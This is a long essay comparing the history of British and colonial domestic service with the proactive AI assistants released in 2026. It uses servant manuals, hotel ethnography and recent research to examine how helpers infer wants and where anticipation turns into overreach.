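# What the history of domestic service shows about anticipatory helpfulness and overreach

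## Domestic service and today's proactive AI assistants

Domestic service is work in another person's household by people whom that household pays, holds under a bond or owns. It includes both the only maid in a small house and the butler in a duke's. For centuries it was one of the most common ways to make a living in Britain, and similar arrangements existed wherever one family could command another person's labour. Employers, called "masters" and "mistresses" in older sources, expected servants to obey orders and also to anticipate what the household needed. A good servant lit the lamp before anyone complained of the dark and brushed the coat before anyone asked, but one who guessed too freely could be dismissed within the month.

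In the autumn of 2026 several technology companies released proactive assistants, which are AI systems that start messages or tasks without a fresh request from the user. They check the user's mail and calendar during the day and produce reminders, drafts or finished work. Their providers, the companies that train and run them, now have to decide how much help the assistants should give unasked and when they should stop and check. Households with servants argued over the same questions for generations, and some of the people in them wrote the arguments down.

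### The servants

In 1900 domestic service was the largest single occupation in Britain. Over a quarter of the four million women at work were servants, according to *The Help and the Helped* (Price, 2013), a review of Lucy Lethbridge's history *Servants*. Until the First World War most Britons either had servants or were servants. Some servants were themselves waited on, since teenagers learned the trade by serving the butler or the housekeeper.

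Exact totals are less certain. Popular histories tend to put the Edwardian figure at a million and a half or slightly more, men included, but the census is a poor basis for such a count. *Staffing the Big House* (McDowell, 2012), a thesis on the country houses of the Yorkshire gentry, describes the problem. Pamela Horn extrapolated from a selection of 1871 census books and arrived at 1.2 million servants. Edward Higgs examined the returns for the Rochdale district from 1851 to 1871 and found that relatives of the householder had entries such as "Housekeeper", which inflated the count. Michael Anderson replied that the 1851 census fell on Mothering Sunday, when many servants had leave to visit their families, so some of those relatives really were servants on a day off. For 1891, McDowell gives an estimate of 783,600 female servants, or 20.6 per cent of working women. That implies a female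 workforce of about 3.8 million, close to Price's four million. The two accounts roughly agree on how many women worked and differ mainly in how many of them they class as servants.

The familiar picture of domestic service is the big house. Eighty people worked indoors for the Duke of Portland, under ten upper servants who had ten under-servants of their own. In a household of that size, the steward was the most senior servant, and he kept the accounts and hired staff. The butler looked after the wine and silver and directed the footmen, who waited at table, answered the door and carried messages. The housekeeper ran the maids and held the keys to the linen and the stores. A valet looked after one man's clothes and personal needs, and a lady's maid did the same for one woman, so these two probably knew more about their employers' habits than anyone else in the house. Price mentions lady's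 maids whose duties included washing their mistresses' loose change, because no one knew where it had been.

Rank governed nearly everything, even air-raid shelters in the Second World War. In one country-house plan that Price quotes, the first cellar had a Wilton carpet and upholstered armchairs. The third, for the chauffeur, boot-boy and gardeners, had a wooden bench and an electric bell, in case the owner wanted male company during the raid.

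McDowell asked whether real households followed the hierarchies in the household manuals. The Yorkshire gentry mostly did, though with fewer male servants and smaller budgets than the aristocracy, partly because a clear ladder of promotion gave servants a reason to stay. Even so, the wage books of Ormesby Hall, one of the houses, show high turnover, so many servants had to guess at the wants of people they had only just met.

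Most households with servants looked nothing like the Duke of Portland's. A tax assessment of 1780 counted 49,475 male servants working for 24,553 employers, about two each, and only rich households could afford to keep men. Much less wealthy households employed women. In 1792 William Pitt, the prime minister, estimated that 90,000 families from "the poorer class of householders" alone had paid the tax on maidservants the year before. The typical servant of the nineteenth century was a young woman who worked alone or with one or two others. A maid-of-all-work cooked, cleaned, carried coal and minded children, and took her orders directly from the mistress. McDowell notes that historians suspect tempers ran higher in these houses because they had less room to keep people apart, physically or socially.

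Distance within the house also affected what servants could notice. Servants once slept at the foot of the master's bed, where they could hear if he had a restless night. In medieval households, masters and servants ate at the same table, and in the seventeenth century Samuel Pepys took it for granted that servants would join in their masters' games. Price dates the back staircase, the attic bedroom and the basement kitchen to the nineteenth century, when the middle class acquired a taste for privacy. Employers also installed dumbwaiters and speaking tubes, and a cook at the other end of a tube knew only what somebody said into it.

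The history of domestic service includes slavery and colonial households as well as paid service in Britain. In the Caribbean, Brazil and the American South, enslaved people cooked, nursed children, dressed their owners and waited at table. They could not quit, and an owner could whip or sell them for misjudging what the owner wanted. In British India and other colonies, European families kept far larger staffs than they could have afforded at home, and gave orders to servants whose language and customs differed from their own. People who served in these households were often attentive in order to stay out of danger, and it would be a mistake to read that as devotion.

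Domestic service shrank after the Edwardian period but did not end. By 1947, 94 per cent of the British households in one survey employed no help, and the number of servants halved between 1951 and 1961. Manners changed too. Price describes a housemaid who called her employers Sir and Madam in 1939, Dr. and Mrs. Mere by the end of the war, and a few years later called the man of the house Dick. But household spending on domestic service has quadrupled since 1978, and some estimates put the number of domestic workers in London back at its Victorian level. Todd, in *Domestic Service and Class Relations in Britain, 1900-1950*, argues that service never disappeared, because part-time cleaners replaced live-in maids. One British household in ten still employed a domestic worker when Todd was writing. Many of today's workers are migrants, such as nannies from the Philippines. An hourly cleaner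 may have dozens of employers and sees much less of each than a valet saw of his one employer.

### What evidence survives

Servants are hard to document because, as Price puts it, "going unnoticed was their job". Instruction manuals are the most plentiful source. Professional authors and employers wrote most of them, for middle-class housewives who wanted to know how grander people managed, and a few experienced servants wrote their own. Servants also wrote memoirs, usually long after the events. Men who had served aristocrats published kiss-and-tell books after the Second World War, while charwomen left few stories as vivid. Letters and diaries mostly give the employer's side, and some are vicious. The writer Katherine Mansfield had to lie down on the sofa after meeting the "dishonest hateful old creature down in the kitchen". In court, servants spoke as witnesses, accusers and defendants,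 and clerks took down some version of their words. People who had escaped or outlived slavery wrote narratives or told their lives to interviewers. Householders and their senior staff kept the wage books. More recently, sociologists and anthropologists have written ethnographies after interviewing domestic workers or taking the jobs themselves. All of these writers had reasons to slant their accounts, and even a plain record of good service is open to dispute. Todd recounts that from the 1960s to the 1980s, some scholars thought employers had trained servants into real obedience, while others thought deference hid quiet defiance.

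### The assistants of autumn 2026

OpenAI had tried the idea a year earlier. *Introducing ChatGPT Pulse* (2025) describes a preview for some paying subscribers in which ChatGPT did research unasked and sent them updates, using their past chats, their feedback and connected apps such as a calendar. The company reasoned that a chatbot limited to answering questions can help only as far as the person knows what to ask, and leaves every next step to that person.

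Meta's Muse brought proactive assistants to a mass audience. In *Profoundly Proactive*, Siegler (2026) wrote on October 27 that Muse was still at the top of the App Store six weeks after its launch. Siegler, an investor and blogger, credits the start-up Instinct with the pattern that the others followed, because it messaged users from the start to tell them what it could do. These assistants monitor a user's inbox, calendar and to-do list, work out what deserves a nudge, and sometimes propose an action. Muse also has a "Feed", which Siegler sees as a remedy for people's tendency not to ask for anything when their options are unlimited.

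Siegler's examples are modest and believable: a reminder to answer a message by the deadline stated in it, or a set of old emails relevant to a question in a current thread. Each saves perhaps five minutes. Siegler is an enthusiast, but reports that most people still have no idea what to do with such a product.

OpenAI released its dots on September 29. The company calls them "always-on agents" in *Introducing dots*. An agent is AI software that carries out tasks with tools such as a web browser. Keverenge (2026), in *OpenAI's answer to Meta Muse is a cute AI agent*, reported at the launch that each dot has its own cloud computer, that it can connect to more than 4,000 apps, and that users can reach it through ChatGPT, Slack or Microsoft Teams. A dot takes the form of a fuzzy coloured character that the user can name. According to OpenAI's *Getting started with your dot*, a new dot begins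 with context from ChatGPT's memory of earlier conversations and picks up the user's working habits from there. The user can pause it at any time.

*OpenAI Dots Run Read-Only Research When Nobody Is Asking* (Southern, 2026) reports that an OpenAI dot reviews connected apps and runs scheduled checks between conversations. OpenAI calls the background work "proactive research", and the tools for it are read-only, so the dot can look at things but not change them. Since late October, some American subscribers have also received texts from their dots. According to OpenAI's *ChatGPT release notes* (2026), the texting service sends updates "that may be relevant for you" without waiting for a message.

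Access widened quickly. At launch, OpenAI limited dots to its more expensive plans and excluded individual subscribers in Britain, Switzerland and the European Economic Area. On December 2, it extended them to the cheaper Plus plan worldwide and to individual subscribers in those markets (*Bringing dots to more people in ChatGPT*). It also switched them on by default for large organisations on its Enterprise plan, so some office workers now have an assistant available because an administrator did not opt out.

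The same announcement has OpenAI's fullest list of what a dot might do for someone at home. The dot notices an unexpected rise in the internet bill and looks for a better deal. It finds that a television bought a few weeks ago now costs $300 less, looks up the shop's price-match policy, and starts a refund request once the user approves. It spots a scheduling conflict at a volunteer event and helps rearrange the shifts. These examples come from OpenAI, so they are better evidence of what the company thinks people want than of what dots reliably do.

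On October 21, Anthropic opened a preview of Claude Duet, through a waiting list, to some paying subscribers in the United States. *Introducing Claude Duet* (2026) describes a product for a narrower audience: professionals and small business owners with too much to keep track of. Duet has the clearest daily routine of the three. Each morning it sends a short brief on the most important items across the user's connected apps. For the rest of the day it monitors those apps and is supposed to send a message only when something needs the user's attention. It also takes on tasks the user hands over, from scheduling a meeting to building a sales forecast.

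Anthropic says the value of Claude Duet lies in its judgment about "what needs you, what can wait, and when to check with you first". A Victorian housekeeper's job required similar judgment. Dotson (2026), in *Anthropic introduces Claude Duet, a proactive AI agent for professionals*, compares Duet to a secretary, and Anthropic promises "discretion", the old word for a servant's restraint in what to say, show and pass on. Dotson also reports the preview's admitted weaknesses. Duet may misread a thread or misjudge what is urgent, and it gives personal errands less priority than work.

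### Anticipation and overreach

Anticipation means supplying what a person wants before they ask for it. Overreach means giving help that goes beyond what they wanted or had authorised.

A valet whose employer is dining out on Thursday anticipates a need when he lays out the evening clothes at six o'clock without being asked. Suppose he also sends the host the employer's regrets, because he has heard the employer grumble about the host all week. Even if he has read the mood perfectly, he has overreached. His authority, meaning what he may do without asking first, covers the clothes but not the employer's friendships.

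*Who OpenAI's always-on agents work for*, an essay on another software company's blog (Reynar, 2026), recounts a software example from OpenAI's launch. An early tester had forgotten to invoice a publication. His dot found the omission, prepared the invoice, and sent it after he approved. If the tester had instead told the editor by telephone that he would waive the fee, his mailbox would have no record of the call, and the dot could not have told from the mail alone whether he had forgotten the invoice or decided not to send it. Had it then sent the invoice without his approval, it would have billed the editor for work the tester had promised for free.

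The word "or" in the definition of overreach matters because what a person wants can differ from what they have authorised. The tester might have been delighted by an invoice he never approved, or resented a stream of alerts he had agreed to during setup. A helper usually finds out only afterwards whether the help was welcome, but can know the limits of their authority in advance. In *How we build safety, security, and privacy into dots* (2026), OpenAI therefore leaves users to define what a dot may do on its own.

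An assistant can overreach without taking any action. Siegler warns that it can annoy people by prompting them too often, or put them off with suggestions that feel "creepy" because of what it knows about them. Such a suggestion may be accurate and still offend, because it shows the person how much the assistant has gathered.

Some of what the companies advertise as initiative is closer to a standing instruction, an order given once that covers all later cases of a kind, such as "Wake me at seven." Duet's morning brief arrives because the user signed up for a service that sends it. OpenAI's December list includes a dot that looks for apartments within the user's budget, but somebody presumably told it about the move and the money. The internet bill is a better example of anticipation, if the user never asked to have it watched. The difference matters when something goes wrong. An employer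 woken at seven on a holiday can correct the order if the servant was following one too literally, but a servant who came up with the early call unprompted has misjudged the employer.

The comparison with servants might fail in several places. A footman could watch his employer's face, while a dot has the calendar and the mail. A maid worked for one household and lived on what it paid her, whereas a provider sells subscriptions to many users at once. Some of what households learned surely depended on wages, class and the fear of dismissal, and may have little bearing on software. Other lessons may carry over because a proactive assistant, like a servant, acts for another person with private knowledge and incomplete instructions.

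## How servants worked out what an employer wanted

Employers told servants much of what they wanted, and the household's routine covered much of the rest. Servants learned more by watching the employer, noticing what people left behind in a room, asking one another, and sometimes keeping written records.

### Orders and routine

*Mrs. Beeton's Book of Household Management* (1861) describes a valet who receives orders twice a day. He gets the first orders at the front door, as he hands over the cane, gloves and hat, and the second when his master comes home to dress for dinner. By then he has visiting cards and messages to deliver, so he does that before taking instructions.

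Robert Roberts had served families in England, France and the United States before he wrote the manual now online as Gore Place's *House Servants Directory*. He thought a book could teach a servant nearly the whole trade, except for the "little ways and notions" of a particular family. An employer who bought his book would only have to explain the rules of the house, which the servant should follow even if he knew they were imperfect. Roberts was selling the book, but he made a sensible distinction between what a servant needed to know about employers in general and what he needed to learn about his own.

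Taylor's *The Present of a Mistress to a Young Servant*, in its sixth edition by 1819, advised girls starting out in small households to learn the rules of a new house as soon as possible and to remember them after being told once. When servants pleaded a bad memory, Taylor blamed inattention, replying that the same girls could remember every trimming on a cap they had seen once and the day their wages were due.

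Taylor wrote from the mistress's side, and a girl who had just come from a house with different rules could easily mix them up. Many servants changed houses every year. Taylor complained that those in country towns did so habitually, chiefly at Michaelmas, the late September feast day. Each time, the girl's knowledge of the old family became useless, and the new family had to explain everything from the beginning.

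Servants could also ask, and skilful ones asked questions that were easy to answer. Roberts told servants never to show a visitor in without first taking the name to the master or mistress. The employer could then say whether to admit the visitor, and the servant didn't have to ask about the friendship. Some employers left a standing instruction to tell visitors they were "not at home".

At dinner, Beeton wanted the footman to make sure every guest had what he required "without asking any questions", apart from quietly naming a dish or a wine if that was the custom of the house. The footman therefore had to rely on routine and observation.

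Much of what looks like anticipation is routine. Before Beeton's gentleman enters his dressing room, the valet has checked the fire, set linen to air in front of it, stropped the razors, laid brushed trousers over the back of a chair and made sure the hot water is ready. Little of this requires insight into the man, since any competent valet would do it for any gentleman. The valet relies on more personal knowledge when he opens the window to freshen the room and closes it early enough to restore the temperature "which he knows his master prefers". Beeton does not explain how he knows, but the master may have told him once, or he may have seen the man shiver.

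### Watching the employer

*Lady's Maids and Their Upward Career Path to Housekeeper* (Jane Austen's World, 2022) quotes an old manual that has the maid "studying her lady's disposition". She should choose ornaments for her mistress's dress that suit the lady's complexion, habits, age and general appearance. Beeton similarly expects the valet to arrange his master's hair to suit the man's age and the style of his face. If the master does not care about clothes and allows it, the valet may also choose an outfit for the occasion. These servants combined knowledge of what people of a certain age and rank usually wore with a sense of what their own employer would accept.

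Beeton gives the groom much the same advice about horses. Some horses refuse their food until they have drunk, so he should "study the temper and habits of his horse" rather than lay down fixed rules. Servants often had to study their employers in the same way, because many employers did not explain what they wanted.

Manuals describe what servants should do, which is not always what people do. *Better Than Your Mother* (Sherman, 2002) describes the practice more closely, though in luxury hotels instead of private houses. Sherman, a sociologist, spent 12 months working in two hotels, given the pseudonyms "Royal Court" and "Luxury Garden", in a large city on the American West Coast. She spent eight months at the Royal Court, an independent hotel with 100 rooms starting at $315 a night, where she did nine different jobs, including parking cars, cleaning rooms and taking room-service orders.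 She then spent four months, mostly as a concierge, at the Luxury Garden, which belonged to an Asian chain and had 160 rooms starting at $475 a night.

Sherman also interviewed 20 hotel clients, whom she found through chains of acquaintances rather than through her hotel jobs, and 30 managers and other people in the industry. She attended staff orientations at three hotels. She had direct experience of the work, but some of her best stories about staff guessing what guests wanted came from managers, who had good reason to remember the successes.

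The training manager at the Luxury Garden used role play to teach new staff to watch guests. She acted out a tired woman massaging her neck and a guest arriving with a crying baby, and asked what each needed. Concierges there stood ready with umbrellas for guests who had not noticed the rain. A server at the Royal Court restaurant decided how sociable to be by standing at the table and seeing whether the diners acknowledged him.

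Some of these inferences are much safer than others. A guest who walks out into the rain without an umbrella probably wants one. The parent with the crying baby might want a cot or warm milk, or might just want the room key as fast as possible. Herbert, one of the clients, described ordering early coffee and signalling to the waiter that his wife and son were asleep next door. The next morning, the same waiter tapped so softly that Herbert almost missed it. This waiter had more to go on, because Herbert had given him one clear signal in an almost identical situation the day before, and if he had been wrong he would only have had to knock again.

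### Traces, colleagues and records

Servants also learned from what people left behind. According to Beeton, the lady's maid begins her working day by looking for mud and small tears on the clothes her mistress took off the night before. A maid who did this every morning could hardly avoid also learning which dresses her mistress actually wore.

Hotel housekeepers depended on traces even more, since guests usually sent them away if they knocked while the room was occupied. One family wrote to the Luxury Garden to praise a housekeeper who had apparently seen cold medicine beside their daughter's bed and left an extra box of tissues. A manager there told Sherman about another housekeeper, who noticed that a guest had eaten a peanut butter cookie but not the chocolate chip one. The next night she left two peanut butter cookies. A manager at a different hotel praised a housekeeper who went through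 guests' rubbish to see what candy they ate and which magazines they read, and recorded her findings in the guest database.

The tissues met a child's obvious need, the medicine was in plain view, and the help was over by morning. The rubbish, by contrast, held things the guests had finished with and probably did not expect anyone to study, and what the housekeeper found went into a lasting record. It was also weaker evidence of what guests wanted, since a magazine in the bin might be a favourite or one the guest disliked enough to throw away.

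Servants could learn the most about what an employer wanted from letters. Writing in 1861, Beeton tells of an old lady in Forfarshire, Scotland, whose servant Andrew used to open the notes he carried. Once, when she was in a hurry, she read him the note herself so that he would not need to stop on the way. Beeton also mentions Jonathan Swift's satirical advice that servants should read their employers' letters in order to serve them better. A proactive AI assistant now reads a user's mail for that purpose, with the user's permission.

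Servants could learn some of an employer's preferences from one another. A new footman could ask the cook how the family took its breakfast, or ask the butler which guests to seat at once. The Luxury Garden's service standards required staff to tell co-workers about a guest's problems so that the guest would not have to repeat them. But staff still took knowledge with them when they left, and Sherman heard returning guests at both hotels ask, "What happened to everyone that knew me?" The same must have happened in country houses with the high turnover that McDowell found at Ormesby Hall.

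Written records remain when staff leave. Beeton's butler entered every bottle he used in a cellar-book, so that the book always matched the contents of the cellar. The book was for stock control, but a butler could also look back through it to work out which wines his master finished and which he avoided. At the hotels, staff kept records on the guests themselves, noting the rooms, pillows, newspapers and foods they preferred. They knew which guest wanted no starch in his clothes and which one insisted that her papaya be sliced with a straight-edged knife, not a serrated one.

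The hotels also kept track of conditions such as alcoholism and diabetes so that staff wouldn't send unsuitable gifts. Otherwise, they might send champagne, a standard gift for a guest who is celebrating, to a recovering alcoholic. This meant the hotels had to record guests' illnesses along with ordinary preferences, such as which pillows they liked.

Many guests loved being remembered. One client, Tom, was "dumbfounded" when a Four Seasons hotel greeted him with plain strawberries instead of chocolate-covered ones, because he had once told the staff he ate a low-fat diet. Sherman also cites a 1998 industry survey by Bowen and Shoemaker on what makes clients loyal to a hotel. On a seven-point scale of importance, 87.5% of clients rated the use of information from their earlier stays a 6 or 7. Its average rating was 6.4, compared with 5.6 for staff recognising the guest by name.

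This strongly supports remembering what guests want, but not every way of finding it out. The survey item mentioned information "from your prior stays" without specifying how the hotel got it. Tom had volunteered his, but a client could give the practice a 7 and still be appalled to learn about the rubbish. A guest's delight also doesn't prove that she already wanted what she was given. Another client praised a surprise cup of chamomile tea that she had not known she wanted.

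### How much an uneaten cookie shows

The manager at the Luxury Garden offered the cookie story as an example of what luxury service means. A small calculation helps show how much the housekeeper really learned from one plate. The numbers are illustrative and do not come from Sherman.

Suppose the housekeeper starts at even odds that the guest prefers peanut butter, so her belief is 0.5. A guest with that preference might still eat both cookies when hungry or neither when full, so let the chance of finding only the peanut butter cookie eaten be 0.8. A guest with no preference might eat both, leave both or pick either one, so let the chance of the same plate be 0.3. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a belief on new evidence, then gives:

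(0.5 × 0.8) ÷ (0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.3) = 0.40 ÷ 0.55 ≈ 0.73

So one plate raises her belief from 0.5 to about 0.73. That is good enough for a decision about cookies, but she would still be wrong about one time in four. If she leaves one of each again and gets the same result, her belief rises to about 0.88.

The answer depends on how likely she thought the preference was before the first plate. If her experience suggests that only one in five guests prefers peanut butter, the first plate raises the probability that this guest does to just 0.4, and she should still bet against it. The second plate also has to be independent evidence. If she always puts the peanut butter cookie nearer the bed, the guest may just be eating whichever one he can reach.

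On the second night, the housekeeper left two peanut butter cookies. This was kind, but it didn't test the guest's preference. If he eats them, she learns only that he will eat peanut butter cookies when there is nothing else, which is also true of a guest with no preference. Her belief that he prefers them should stay at about 0.73 however many empty plates she collects, but she could mistake each one for confirmation.

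A housekeeper who stops leaving chocolate chip cookies also loses the chance to discover that she was wrong. Suppose she had kept offering both kinds until she was 88% sure that the guest preferred peanut butter, and then found only the chocolate chip cookie eaten. If a peanut butter lover does that one night in twenty, and a guest with no preference does it three nights in ten, her belief should fall to about 54%, almost back to where she began. An easy fix is to leave an occasional chocolate chip cookie next to the two peanut butter ones.

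Acting on any remembered preference can hide whether it still holds. A valet who lays out the grey coat every morning because his master once chose it will see his master in grey every day, whether or not the master still prefers it. An assistant that stops mentioning concerts because the user skipped two gets no further evidence of whether the user likes them.

### How assistants infer what a user wants

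A proactive assistant has rough equivalents of most of the servant's sources. Its memory of past conversations includes orders and stray remarks, the calendar shows routine, and the mail contains many traces of what the user has been doing. But the assistants described earlier mostly can't watch the user, as a footman could watch his master from behind the chair. If two friends stop meeting for a weekly lunch and neither deletes it, the calendar will go on showing it. A footman who brought the coat every Tuesday and saw his master stay in his armchair would realise within a couple of weeks that the lunches had stopped.

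*PASK* (Xie, Hu and colleagues, 2026) describes an assistant that follows a live stream of text, such as a conversation or a meeting, and tries to detect needs that the user has not stated. The assistant has three kinds of memory: one for the user's stable traits and the most important recent observations, one for the current session, and a long-term store that it searches when necessary.

After each new piece of text, the main model chooses between staying silent, giving a quick answer from the conversation so far, and searching its long-term memory for information about the user. To search, the system summarises the recent context, picks out the important names and things, and uses them to look up memories. A second, smaller model keeps only the relevant results, and the main model then decides whether to speak.

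Xie and colleagues trained the main model on about 102,000 synthetic and real-world examples and tested it on data from users who had consented. The model matched a fast version of Google's Gemini 3 when response time was limited. They also found that language models in general were still weak at the task, and that many could help well or stay silent well, but not both.

### Learning from a thousand simulated people

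Like a new servant, a new assistant has to be useful before it knows the user, and early mistakes are damaging. In *After Talking with 1,000 Personas*, Xuan, Wu and colleagues (2026) tried a solution much like Roberts's. They first trained the assistant generally, using simulated people, and then adjusted it to the individual.

They took 1,000 adult personas from a dataset that reflects American census statistics, and had the language model GPT-4.1 write a week of activities for each. At various points in the week an assistant proposed some help. GPT-4.1, playing the persona, judged whether the help was welcome, gave reasons, and described what would have been better. This produced about 100,000 training examples, which the researchers sorted into five kinds of preference:

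- when to speak ("Notify about deliveries after 6pm on weekdays")
- which goals matter most, such as saving energy over convenience
- how much the assistant may do alone ("Always ask before purchases over $50")
- how to phrase things
- how to adapt to different places and situations

Five human raters checked 600 of the examples, and 67.4% of their ratings were "usable", 24.9% "borderline" and 7.7% "unusable". Work and productivity made up 24% of the activities in the simulated weeks, compared with 6.5% in real time-use data for similar people.

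The researchers then trained a small model, one that can run on a phone, to recognise which preferences mattered in a situation and to respond accordingly. To fit it to an individual, they used activation steering, which changes the numbers inside a model while it runs instead of retraining it. When a user rejects or ignores a suggestion, or gives it a low rating, the system compares two patterns of internal activity: the one that the unwanted message produces and the one that the user's written correction produces. The difference between the averages of the two patterns gives a direction, v, for that kind of preference. For later replies, the system shifts the model's internal state h along all five directions:

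h′ = h + α₁v₁ + α₂v₂ + … + α₅v₅

Each α is the strength of one adjustment. It grows, up to a cap, when the user repeats a complaint. It shrinks when no recent feedback supports it, so unconfirmed preferences gradually fade, which partly solves the cookie problem. Counting an ignored message as a complaint seems riskier, because the user may have been driving.

In simulation, the general training worked well. The main timing score measures how often the assistant's choice to speak or stay silent matched the simulated user's judgment. The untrained model scored 0.140, far worse than random guessing. Training on good replies alone raised the score to 0.393, and training on the five kinds of preference raised it to 0.817. With steering, it reached about 0.875, close to the 0.896 achieved by retraining the model on each user's choices.

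So most of the improvement came from the general lessons. In situations that were not in the model's training, the extra benefit of steering was not statistically clear, and ratings of overall quality did not improve. Another way of personalising, which showed the model the five most relevant recent interactions, made quality worse. Xuan and colleagues suspect that this method gave too much weight to recent cases, as the housekeeper did with the cookies. Increasing the number of personas from 10 to 100 brought large gains, but increasing it from 100 to 1,000 brought none.

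A bigger worry is that the assistant had apparently learned a good deal about GPT-4.1's version of what people want. GPT-4.1 generated the training data and also simulated most of the test users. When Llama-3.1-70B simulated the users instead, the timing score fell from 0.875 to 0.404, and with Claude Sonnet 4 it was 0.546.

The researchers also tested the system on 34 real people. Each saw ten everyday scenes with two replies, one from the personalised assistant and one from an ordinary baseline, and chose the more appropriate one. They picked the personalised reply 62% of the time. They often objected to suggestions that came too early or too late, even when the content was reasonable, and they liked replies that asked before acting.

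This is encouraging, but it does not show that the assistant had worked out what the participants wanted, because it had fitted its replies to invented personas they knew nothing about. The result is better evidence that the training taught good manners in general, as a servants' manual might. The sample was also small, and 29 of the 34 participants were under 35.

In a second experiment, the same people went through ten more scenes and gave feedback after each. The assistant adapted to the feedback for one group, stayed the same for another, and alternated for a third. The adaptive version got higher average ratings for trust, comfort and satisfaction, and several people with the unchanging version noticed that their ratings made no difference. The researchers treat these results as descriptive because each group had only about 11 people. The participants were also reacting to illustrated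 stories, not to an assistant that had worked with their own mail for a month.

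## How servants were trained in discretion

A servant who had worked out what an employer wanted still had to provide it unobtrusively, and sometimes had to hold back from providing it at all. Few young people knew how to do this when they entered service. They learned from older servants, manuals and scoldings, and they had good reason to learn quickly, because an employer who dismissed them could also keep them from finding another job.

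### Starting at the bottom

Samuel Adams entered service as a footboy in 1770, and over the next fifty years he worked as a groom, footman, valet, butler and house steward. His wife Sarah started as a maid-of-all-work and spent more than twenty years as housekeeper of a very large establishment. In *The complete servant* (1825), Adams and Adams claimed no skill as authors and offered this experience instead.

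Beeton thought the chance of rising within a household kept servants well behaved. In families that had always employed menservants, the children of dependants learned "the mysteries of the household" step by step, and could hope to become butler or house steward. A servant in a smaller house had to look elsewhere for promotion and needed the employer's goodwill to get it.

Starting in junior posts also kept beginners away from delicate moments. At the dinners Beeton describes, the junior attendants carry dishes in and out, then leave once dessert is on the table. Only the butler and footman stay behind the chairs while the diners talk over their wine. A manual reprinted in *Serving 19th C. Style* (2009) warns young maids that they will need practice waiting at table before they may serve at a large formal dinner.

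Beginners in a big house learned from its layout where they should not be. The back stairs and basement kitchens that Price describes let them move coal and dirty water without meeting the family. In houses with only one staircase, servants avoided the family by timing their work. Roberts writes in *The House Servant's Directory* (1827) that an hour's work before the family rises is worth two afterwards, because the servant can finish the dirtiest jobs without interruption and change his clothes before breakfast.

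A maid who worked alone had no senior servant to copy and only her mistress to teach her. Patmore's *The servant's behaviour book* (1859) offered hints on manners and dress to maids in such small households. *The Servants' Practical Guide* (1880), published anonymously, explained to mistresses how to instruct servants who were inexperienced or "indifferently" trained, according to Museums of History NSW's *Guides for masters and mistresses*. In a sentence that The Service Society quotes, the guide warns that without well-trained servants "domestic machinery is completely thrown out of gear", which puts even the best hostess at a disadvantage. At a dinner party, for example, guests should not notice the work of serving them, but they will if the hostess has to call instructions across the table.

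### What Roberts taught

Roberts was an African American butler who worked for Christopher Gore and other prominent Bostonians, according to the New England Historical Society's *The House Servant's Directory*. His manual, which went through three printings, had to please employers because they were expected to buy it. Gore ordered six dollars' worth of copies shortly before his death. The publishers recommended the book as an attempt to improve "the morals and awkwardness of domestics", and remarked that some of its intended readers were rather slow. Roberts is much kinder to them, and addresses his advice to Joseph and David, two young men about to enter service.

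Roberts wants Joseph and David to do their work "without being ordered by the lady of the family". A servant who waits for her to give him each job will always be rushed, and she will have to think of everything. His main remedy is a fixed routine. For example, they should set up the bedroom candlesticks in the morning, without having to guess who will write a letter, because somebody often wants a flame during the day to seal one.

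Roberts asks for closer attention at dinner. In the chapter online as Gore Place's *HSD Section Two and Three*, he tells Joseph to ask the cook what is coming, so that he can put everything he needs in the room beforehand. Joseph then stands about a yard behind the person at the foot of the table and slightly to the left, where he can see all the plates. He should not wait for people to ask for things, because a bashful guest might go without bread or sauce rather than speak up. Roberts lists what guests are most likely to want, such as mustard with duck and mint sauce with lamb. When the guests seem to have stopped eating, Joseph watches the host or hostess for the signal to clear.

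He must do all this quietly. Roberts recommends thin pumps for dinner and slippers for the early morning, and tells Joseph to lay each dirty knife in its tray without rattling it. Gore Place's *HSD Section Four and Five* says that a servant should never try to start a conversation with employers or their visitors, and should answer questions politely in as few words as possible. Roberts had heard replies so impertinent that they made his "blood run cold".

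But Roberts wanted servants to speak up about their work. He said a new servant should examine all the lamps in the house and immediately tell his employers about any he can't fix. The rule against starting conversations was about social rank, and it allowed reports that the employer needed.

### Beeton's helpful offenders

Beeton says a footman should be attentive to all and "obtrusive to none". He should tread lightly (creaking shoes are "an abomination"), offer sauces without remark, and open champagne without a pop. If a guest is making the whole table laugh, the footman should behave as if he has not heard the jokes. In the drawing room, he should watch the lights and ignore the card games.

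Beeton's two examples of servants who got this wrong are more useful than the rule, because both men were right about what they had noticed. In one, a Scottish gentleman was taking wine with each of the ladies at his table and missed one. His servant nudged him on the shoulder and said, "What ails you at her in the green gown?" The servant meant well, but Beeton would rather he let the lady go unnoticed than make his master look ridiculous.

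The other man, John, was a footman who shared his mistress's love of cribbage. While handing round tea and toast at her parties, he would tell her when her hand was worth more than she had counted. Beeton says he would rather have lost twenty jobs than witness a miscount. Beeton is fond of him and thinks other servants might copy many of his qualities, but not his habit of correcting the count.

Both men correctly judged what their employers wanted in the narrow sense. The gentleman presumably wanted to greet all his guests, and the lady wanted to score her points. The servants overreached by correcting their employers in front of company. Beeton doesn't expect a servant to correct such omissions, even if he has time to notice them, and she doesn't suggest a quiet word as an alternative. This spares the master some embarrassment but leaves the guest slighted, which is tolerable when only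 a glass of wine is at stake. It would be a poor rule if the master were about to pass nuts to someone whom they made ill.

Beeton asks valets and lady's maids to speak of their employers with "delicate reserve," in praise as well as blame, even when the employers are absent.

### What employers feared

Jonathan Swift's *Directions to Servants*, published in 1745, is a mock manual that teaches servants to behave badly. Swift had been collecting grievances for 28 years, according to Futility Closet's *Human Relations* (2015), and Samuel Johnson thought he must have taken notes, because nobody could remember so many particulars.

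Swift's servants are indiscreet. They trade their master's secrets for those of other families, and after a scolding they mutter on the stairs just loudly enough for him to hear. In a passage that Susan (2011) quotes, they treat the kitchen as the proper place to settle "the grand affairs of the family", including those of their mistress's chamber.

Many of the other jokes are about servants who do too little. If the groom is drunk and the master orders the butler to shut the stable door, Swift advises the butler to reply that he doesn't understand horses. He also tells servants to leave a pail of dirty water on the darkest part of the back stairs, where people can fall over it. Because the back stairs kept housework out of sight, they also hid bad work. The jokes suggest that an employer could be as exasperated by a servant who used the limits of his job as an excuse as by one who ignored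 them.

Swift's satire is better evidence of what annoyed him than of how servants usually behaved, but some of it matches the rules he made for his own household in December 1733. Rumbold (2021), in *Laws for the Dean's Servants*, notes that these rules confirm Swift's particular concern with drunkenness, lying and unauthorised absence. A manservant who got drunk had to forfeit a crown of his wages by signing a receipt for money he had not received.

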